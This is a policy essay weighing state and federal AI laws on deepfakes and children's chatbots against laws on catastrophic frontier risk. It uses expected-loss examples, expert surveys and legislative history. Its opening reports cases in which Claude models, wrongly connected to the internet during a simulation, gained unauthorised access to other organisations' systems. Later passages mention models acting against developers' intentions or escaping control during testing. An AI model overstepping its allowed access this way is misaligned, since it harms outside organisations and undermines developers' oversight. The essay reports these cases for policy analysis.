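Whether catastrophic risks meet the evidence standard depends on what counts as evidence. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but some models have done things on a small scale that could lead to one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases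 as serious. Chris Painter, president of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, discussed incidents of this kind at a September hearing on "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

Four break-ins are weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Without one, nobody can show that the risk is negligible either.

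### A worked example of expected loss

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that sexual deepfakes harm 40,000 people a year in a country, at a cost equivalent to $10,000 each, or $400 million in total. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has probability p in any given year, so its expected loss is p × $1 trillion a year. This equals the loss from deepfakes when p is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, so catastrophe is the larger problem only if the true probability is higher than that.

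But a legislature chooses between laws, so it also needs to know how much of each harm a law would prevent:

expected saving = probability × loss × share of the loss that the law prevents

Deepfakes are already causing harm, so the probability of that harm is 1. A deepfake law that prevented 30% of it would save $120 million a year. The table shows how much a frontier safety law would save if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth or a tenth.

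| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Saving if the law cuts the chance by 1% | Saving if the law cuts the chance by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, the expected loss from it is 25 times the loss from deepfakes. A frontier law that cut that chance by 1% would save less than the deepfake law, while one that cut it by 10% would save about eight times as much. So two people who agree on the size of both harms could still disagree about which law to pass first.

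The example leaves out the cost of complying with each law. It also treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than a thousand separate losses of $1 billion, but anyone who cares about irreversibility would give the catastrophe more weight. The ranking matters only if the two laws compete for time or support, because otherwise a legislature can pass both.

### What 272 experts thought

One source of real probabilities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. This one ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

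Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far above the threshold in California's frontier law. The experts did this once for business as usual and once for a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

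| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

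These probabilities are probably too high. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, including AI that works less well for some groups than for others. That risk seems unlikely to do harm comparable to a million deaths by 2030, so some experts may have used the top of the scale loosely. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters.

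But the estimates could be far too high and still matter. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If the true figure were a tenth of that, and the disaster cost only the minimum of $100 billion, the expected loss would be about $460 million a year, slightly more than the invented loss from deepfakes.

The researchers also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The experts had clear preferences but were far from agreeing on one priority.

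These results give little support for favoring deepfake laws over frontier laws by 67 to two, but they do not show that this balance is wrong. The study has no separate category for deepfakes. Election deepfakes fall under disinformation, one of the experts' main concerns, while sexual deepfakes share a category with fraud, blackmail and cheating at school. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm but omits psychological distress, which is often the main injury to victims of sexual deepfakes. The researchers also did not ask which risks a law could reduce most easily. Experts gave lower estimates when they assumed pragmatic efforts, which suggests they think action would help, but each may have imagined different measures.

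Salience may have affected the experts too. Emotional dependence on chatbots belongs to a category that ranked eighth among their concerns but only 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience could explain the gap, or that the experts cared about something the scale did not measure.

Other specialists worry less. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 machine learning researchers and 400 US voters. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The voters rated existential risks as more likely than the researchers did, the reverse of what Wiener observed about experts and rare catastrophes. Only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, so they may not represent their field. The paper concludes that governments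 should balance their efforts across all kinds of risk. That is reasonable, but a legislature can't determine the right balance from opinions about likelihood and damage.

### The case for present harms and Price's reply

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial against "doomsday talk". An extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two objections. The first is that the idea of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The second is that it allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate while other communities have little say.

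Alex Hanna, who studies AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that deepfake pornography, wrongful arrests and surveillance were the real threat, and that companies' talk of extinction directed regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

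The objection to who dominates the debate is fair whether or not the danger is real. Other parts of the case now look weaker. Three states have regulated frontier developers since 2023, so warnings of catastrophe did not prevent regulation and may have encouraged it. Hanna and Bender also relied on the claim that language models cannot reason, which is hard to defend now that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography serious enough to concern the National Security Agency.

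State legislatures have not followed Hanna and Bender's advice either. The present harms Hanna and Bender list include discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Victims often cannot see these harms, and broad bills against algorithmic discrimination have mostly failed. Someone who wants present harms to come first could still think that legislatures have chosen the wrong ones.

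*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It said that industry leaders should shut down their data centres if they really thought existing systems or their immediate successors could wipe out humanity. None has done so, but according to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported by September 2026 that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Some researchers and industry leaders also wanted to slow AI development soon. This weakens the suggestion that the people warning about the danger do not believe in it, though it does not prove that the danger is urgent.

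In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

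Price concludes that people who want others to take the risk seriously need to show only that it is not negligible, whereas people who want to dismiss it need to be almost certain that it is. One objection is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we should rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply depends partly on estimates that critics reject, but they would need strong evidence to lower those estimates enough to ignore the risk, and they have not produced it.

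Price's rule supports scrutinizing a risk more clearly than it supports any particular law. In the worked example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is far too high to ignore, yet a weak frontier law would save much less than the deepfake law. The rule is therefore a better argument for laws that make companies assess and report their risks, as the three state frontier laws do, than for costly restrictions. Price wants governments to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

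### When ordinary harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms can grow into catastrophes, though most people in this dispute treat the two as separate problems. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a very advanced AI system causes a sudden disaster. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

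Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust one another fail to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

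California's single-incident definition could cover the cyberattack but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. If Kasirzadeh is right, laws against election deepfakes also offer some protection against catastrophe. Laws on sexual deepfakes are harder to justify this way because they mainly protect individuals rather than public trust. Job losses and surveillance matter at least as much as deepfakes in the scenario, and legislatures have done less about them.

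One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more interconnected, citing the spread of COVID-19. But the world recovered from the pandemic partly because scientists in different countries shared their work, so close connections can also help recovery. Kasirzadeh also gives no probability for the scenario, and almost any social problem could contribute to some imaginable collapse. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors watch for harms that are building up, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. That is a reason to work on both kinds of harm rather than to put visible ones first.

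The two kinds of harm can also overlap more directly. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* points out that a flawed and not very intelligent AI system could have drastic consequences if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.

### The cost of waiting

Dealing with visible harms first is easier to defend if the catastrophic risk is still small and legislators can act before it grows. Some evidence suggests it is still small. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. They agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. The review relied only on Anthropic's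 internal report and did not cover other companies.

Limited capabilities will not protect anyone for long if models keep improving. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A legislature that waits for clear evidence may therefore not see it even after it exists, which is a good argument for requiring disclosure early.

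The invented figures also show why timing matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 this year and triples every year, and a frontier law would cut it by 10%. The law would save $10 million in the first year, $30 million in the second, $90 million in the third and $270 million in the fourth. The deepfake law saves $120 million a year, so the frontier law becomes more valuable in the fourth year. If a frontier law takes two years to write, pass and bring into force, legislators need to start at the beginning of the second year, when the danger still looks minor.

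Waiting has advantages too. Researchers may find better ways to measure the danger, and a law written later is less likely to rely on an outdated threshold. If progress in AI slowed, strict early rules would impose costs for little benefit. These are good reasons to start with testing and reporting, which cost relatively little if the danger turns out to be small, but weaker reasons to do nothing.

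States were right to pass laws on sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots when they did, because the injuries were real and the laws had a reasonable chance of reducing them. Most states had little reason to pass their own frontier law once California, New York and Illinois had covered the leading developers. Congress is more open to criticism, because it could set stronger rules for the whole country and has not yet done so. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a million can reasonably accept that delay, but anyone who thinks it is one in a thousand and rising should want Congress to act before there are victims.

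## Do laws on visible harms build or use up the capacity to govern larger risks?

States may have been right to start with deepfakes and chatbots, but those laws could affect how well governments deal with catastrophic risk later. The laws could help by giving governments trained staff and working audits, or hurt by taking up time that legislators would otherwise have spent on frontier models.

Capacity here means what a government needs in order to regulate AI well:

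- expert staff who can judge what a developer tells them;
- legal definitions that cover the right companies and systems;
- channels for reporting incidents;
- powers to audit companies and punish violations;
- legislators who know the subject well enough to write and amend laws.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, directly created some capacity to govern larger risks. It lets companies and the public report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and it requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (California Governor's Office, 2025). A law on deepfakes or chatbots adds to that capacity only if what it creates can also be used to govern frontier models.

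### California's chatbot and audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, and the next day he signed Adam's Law on children's chatbots. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither audit law requires companies to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the framework a "first step" towards a system with more required audits.

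An earlier version of SB 813 would also have created a state commission on AI standards, according to a California Assembly committee paper. CIO Dive does not mention the commission in its account of the signed law. If legislators dropped the commission, the state lost the part of the bill most likely to provide permanent expert staff.

Tobey and colleagues point out that Adam's Law is the only US law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, six months before the first audits under Illinois's frontier law. If the same firms do both kinds of audit, some of their early experience will come from the chatbot audits.

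*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) sets out the duties in detail. The table compares them with what a frontier law needs, though the judgements in the second column are debatable.

| Duty for operators that allow children | Useful for frontier models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Mostly | Rules on auditors' independence can cover both, but auditors need different technical skills |
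| Risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | Partly | The procedure is similar, but the assessment covers harms to children, such as psychological harm and loss of privacy |
| Published child safety policy | Partly | It resembles the safety frameworks that frontier developers already publish |
| Crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm | No | It deals with one user at a time |
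| Age checks, parental controls and time limits | No | They control who uses a chatbot and for how long, not what the model can do |

Some of the duties, such as the time limits, are very specific. By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). No similar rule would reduce the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon.

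Adam's Law also covers different companies at a different stage. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to Californians, and an operator that keeps children out avoids most of its requirements. A frontier model can be dangerous before anyone offers it to the public, for instance if it escapes its developer's control during testing. The reporting channels are separate too. Under SB 243, chatbot operators report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which has no obvious use for information about cyberattacks.

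The two audit laws are therefore more useful for catastrophic risk than Adam's Law, but they did not grow out of chatbot laws. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) dates from February 2025, before any state had a companion chatbot law. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 1064, the children's chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, was a co-author. SB 1047 had included yearly audits in 2024, so the idea of auditing AI companies may have spread from frontier bills to bills on children's chatbots.

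Incidents involving frontier models also affected the politics of the audit laws, which MLex (2026) linked to concern about AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws. BSA, the software trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. This worry is reasonable, since an audit against a poor standard can give false comfort. But Illinois will require frontier audits from 2028 whether or not the standards are ready, so early practice should help.

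### State committees and experienced sponsors

Migineishvili and colleagues report that thirty-one states have set up AI committees. They cite an earlier finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but legislators who already wanted to regulate AI were probably more likely to create them. The finding also doesn't cover frontier laws, and the committees' reports offer little help with those.

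A few states have given such groups more useful work. MLex reports that Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes on independent auditing. But the expert group most clearly linked to a frontier law, which advised Newsom before SB 53, came out of a dispute over catastrophic risk.

Sponsors can also carry knowledge from one subject to another. Two years after Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, they were negotiating a frontier bill with Thune. The frontier bill builds on broader AI legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had worked on in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They introduced that legislation in 2023, before the Take It Down Act, so this case may not show a move from a narrow subject to a larger one.

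Other sponsors addressed larger risks first. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI. A month later, they introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Wiener wrote SB 1047 before he co-authored the bill on auditors.

Manny Rutinel may become an example. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that he co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination and won a seat in the US House in November 2026 with AI accountability in his platform. He will enter the House knowing how a broad AI law can fail, since Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

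These cases show that the same people often work on both kinds of harm, but not that the first bill led to the second. Sponsors who passed one deepfake law and never returned to AI are also missing from these cases, because they get little coverage.

### Enforcement powers and staff

Officials have used ordinary consumer protection powers to investigate frontier developers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent AI security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, tried to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Evidently, a state that starts by addressing harm to consumers can go on to seek controls on frontier models.

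The powers involved are mostly much older than AI, so this does not show that new laws on deepfakes or chatbots add capacity. Age checks are a better example of one recent law supporting another. When an app store cannot supply a user's age, Adam's Law relies on the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general was already writing regulations, so legislators did not have to create a new standard for chatbots. But both laws concern children online, and going from one to the other is a much smaller step than going on to regulate frontier models.

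The staff who enforce these laws have limited time, and cases about children offer more reward than cases under the frontier laws. In August 2026, 52 attorneys general from states and territories announced a settlement with Meta over harm to young social media users. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The penalty for a first violation of any of the three state frontier laws is at most $1 million. An attorney general with one spare team of lawyers would have good financial and political reasons to assign it to the children's case.

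Those offices may still learn a useful skill from the settlement. Meta agreed to let an independent auditor check that it keeps to the terms, so state lawyers will have to learn to read an outside audit of a large technology company. They would need the same skill to enforce Illinois's frontier law.

### Do visible harms take time from larger ones?

California's record suggests that legislatures can pass more than one kind of AI law at a time. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within about two weeks of each other in 2025. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 35 technology bills that he signed that month: two on audits, 13 on children's online safety, seven on data centres and 13 more on AI. One of the 13 AI bills bans employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of that bill in 2025,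 so the attention to children evidently did not keep it from becoming law.

But California's legislature works for most of the year and has a large professional staff. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days, and Texas's lasts 140 days every two years. A committee in either state that spends a week on chatbots has much less time for anything else.

In Nebraska, a law on a visible harm may have displaced one on a larger risk. A 2026 bill covering both catastrophic risk and child safety failed, while chatbot rules passed separately. Once legislators could protect children without regulating frontier models, they had less reason to do both. But it is equally possible that they disliked the frontier provisions from the start, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one state.

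Time is scarcer in Congress, where Cruz cancelled a session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September that he saw no AI solution about to reach a vote, and he also mentioned the tight timetable. But Republican leaders had stronger objections than lack of time, and dropping the child safety bills would not have changed their minds. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, Roll Call reported.

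Visible-harm bills also stalled. On September 30 Cruz blocked a bill by Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Before the election, the only AI measure that seemed able to pass dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). If laws on visible harms had been using up Congress's limited time, more of them should have passed.

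Passing a chatbot law might also make legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. This is plausible for members who don't follow the subject closely, but it doesn't match what has happened in the states with frontier laws. New York passed a second chatbot law in October 2026, ten months after its governor first signed the RAISE Act, and California has kept adding both chatbot and frontier laws.

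### Child safety in exchange for preemption

The most direct way for a visible harm to reduce the capacity to govern larger ones is a political trade. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass:

- the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms do more to protect minors;
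- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people legal control over AI copies of their voice and appearance;
- a federal requirement for age verification.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Blackburn was leading the work on the text, and free speech groups objected. The block on state AI laws could have seriously set back efforts to govern catastrophic risk. If it had covered existing laws and begun in January 2027, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws could not have operated until 2030, and Illinois's first audits would have come at least two years late.

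Congress considered two other proposals in 2026 that would have overridden state laws, but these offered federal rules on frontier models in return.

| Proposal | What supporters offered | What states would lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Blackburn package, June | Federal laws on child safety, digital copies and age verification | Power to regulate AI for three years | Congress had not passed it by the end of November |
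| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Federal disclosure and audit rules for frontier developers | Power to add their own duties of the same kind for three years | It had not advanced by September, and Lori Trahan later proposed a version without preemption |
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks and a power to block unsafe models | Their own AI laws | Talks stalled in late September |

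Cruz told Everett and Gold that the Senate draft lacked bipartisan agreement (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Stan reported that part of the disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

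Democrats then won both chambers and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This makes a trade on the White House's terms less likely, though still possible. Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act while it still overrode state laws, and both Newsom and the largest AI companies want national standards.

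Concern about children has also protected the states' power to regulate frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Blackburn had first agreed to a compromise with Senator Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it failed to protect children and artists. California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, less than three months after the vote. The following year Blackburn was negotiating a similar moratorium, because this time the White House offered the child safety laws she wanted. Groups that care mainly about visible harms are therefore valuable allies for supporters of state frontier laws, but only until someone offers them enough of the protections they want.

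### Comparing the states

If activity on AI builds capacity, the most active states should be more likely to have frontier laws. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 271 major state actions on AI over several years, including laws, regulations and executive orders. The five most active states account for 98 of them.

| State | Major AI actions | Party in full control in 2026 | Frontier safety law |
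|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38 | Democratic | Yes |
| Texas | 16 | Republican | No |
| Illinois | 15 | Democratic | Yes |
| New York | 15 | Democratic | Yes |
| Utah | 14 | Republican | No |

Neither Texas nor Utah is on the American Enterprise Institute's October list of states with frontier laws. Texas's general AI act of 2025 mostly restricts government bodies.

All three frontier laws come from the five most active states. If three of the 50 states had passed such laws at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,000, so the association is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It counts against the idea that passing many AI laws leaves a state unable to pass a frontier law. But the activity count includes every kind of AI action, even the California and New York frontier laws themselves, so it does not establish that laws on visible harms led to frontier laws. Having a deepfake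 law barely predicts having a frontier law, because 44 of the 47 states with deepfake laws have no frontier law.

Party could explain the difference within the top five, since the three states with frontier laws are Democratic and the two without are Republican. But with only five states, a split this neat would happen by chance one time in ten. Democratic control alone is also not enough to produce a frontier law. Thirteen other states were under full Democratic control in 2026 and had no such law, including Colorado, which has passed some of the country's most ambitious AI legislation. Brennen nevertheless describes Democratic states as slowly advancing frontier regulation.

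The AI industry's location also complicates the comparison. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so its legislators can easily find engineers to advise them and have a strong claim to regulate the companies. Those companies also have more influence there as employers and taxpayers. New York and Illinois, unlike Utah, have large economies that developers cannot easily abandon. A large, rich state can also afford more legislative staff, who would help it pass more AI laws of every kind. Laws on visible harms and laws on frontier models would then tend to appear in the same states, even if neither led to the other.

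Texas may soon provide a better test. Its legislature next meets in regular session in 2027, when the state will have a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a moratorium on data centres. If Texas then passes a law on frontier AI, its experience with AI legislation will look more important than it does now, though the change of governor could also explain the law.

### Small laws in other fields

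American drug regulation is an encouraging precedent, but Congress strengthened it only after a mass poisoning. The federal act of 1906 mainly dealt with contaminated products and false labels. It did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe, but it gave federal inspectors a law to enforce, and by 1933 their agency had helped draft a much stronger one. That bill was still before Congress in 1937, when a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Inspectors could seize it only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the stronger law in 1938.

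The narrow law produced the staff, the draft and even the legal grounds for stopping the poison, but Congress did not act until people had died. If the same happened with AI, laws on visible harms would leave governments better prepared to regulate after a catastrophe but no more likely to act before one.

Small laws can also create businesses that want larger ones. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) argued that support for renewable energy helps create industries that later back limits on carbon emissions. Registered AI auditors could become a similar source of support, since they would gain from a law requiring more companies to hire them. That is a reason to expect them to support frontier audits, but also to be sceptical when they say the audits are necessary.

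The best experimental evidence for the opposite effect also comes from climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found across six experiments that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The measure seems to have given people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. When the researchers explained how little it would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax.

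The two climate measures had the same goal, but few people would expect a chatbot law to prevent an attack with a biological weapon. Laws on visible AI harms should therefore do less to crowd out laws on catastrophic ones. The more serious danger is that a weak frontier law will crowd out a strong one, because a legislator could reasonably believe that the weak law had already dealt with the risk.

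### Data that would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would come from tracking individual legislators. Researchers could compare sponsors whose chatbot or deepfake bills narrowly passed with sponsors whose similar bills narrowly failed, then count how many in each group later introduced a bill on frontier AI. The successful sponsors should be more likely to introduce one if passing the first law builds knowledge and confidence, and less likely if it leaves them feeling that they have dealt with AI. This comparison is fairer than one across all legislators because everyone in both groups cared enough about AI to sponsor a bill.

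Comparing whole states will probably be too weak a test for some years. Suppose that four of the 14 states that passed companion chatbot laws in early 2026 introduce frontier bills in 2027, along with four of the other 36. The rates would be 29% and 11%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the chatbot states about one time in seven. Counting bills over several sessions would help, as would separating states by party and session length.

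Attorneys general could publish how many staff hours they spend on children's cases and on frontier developers. If hours on children's cases rose while hours on frontier developers fell, that would show that children's cases were displacing the other work. California's registry and the Illinois audits should show whether the same people can audit both children's chatbots and frontier developers. From 2028, anyone will be able to check whether the same firms do both, provided that both sets of records include the firms' names.
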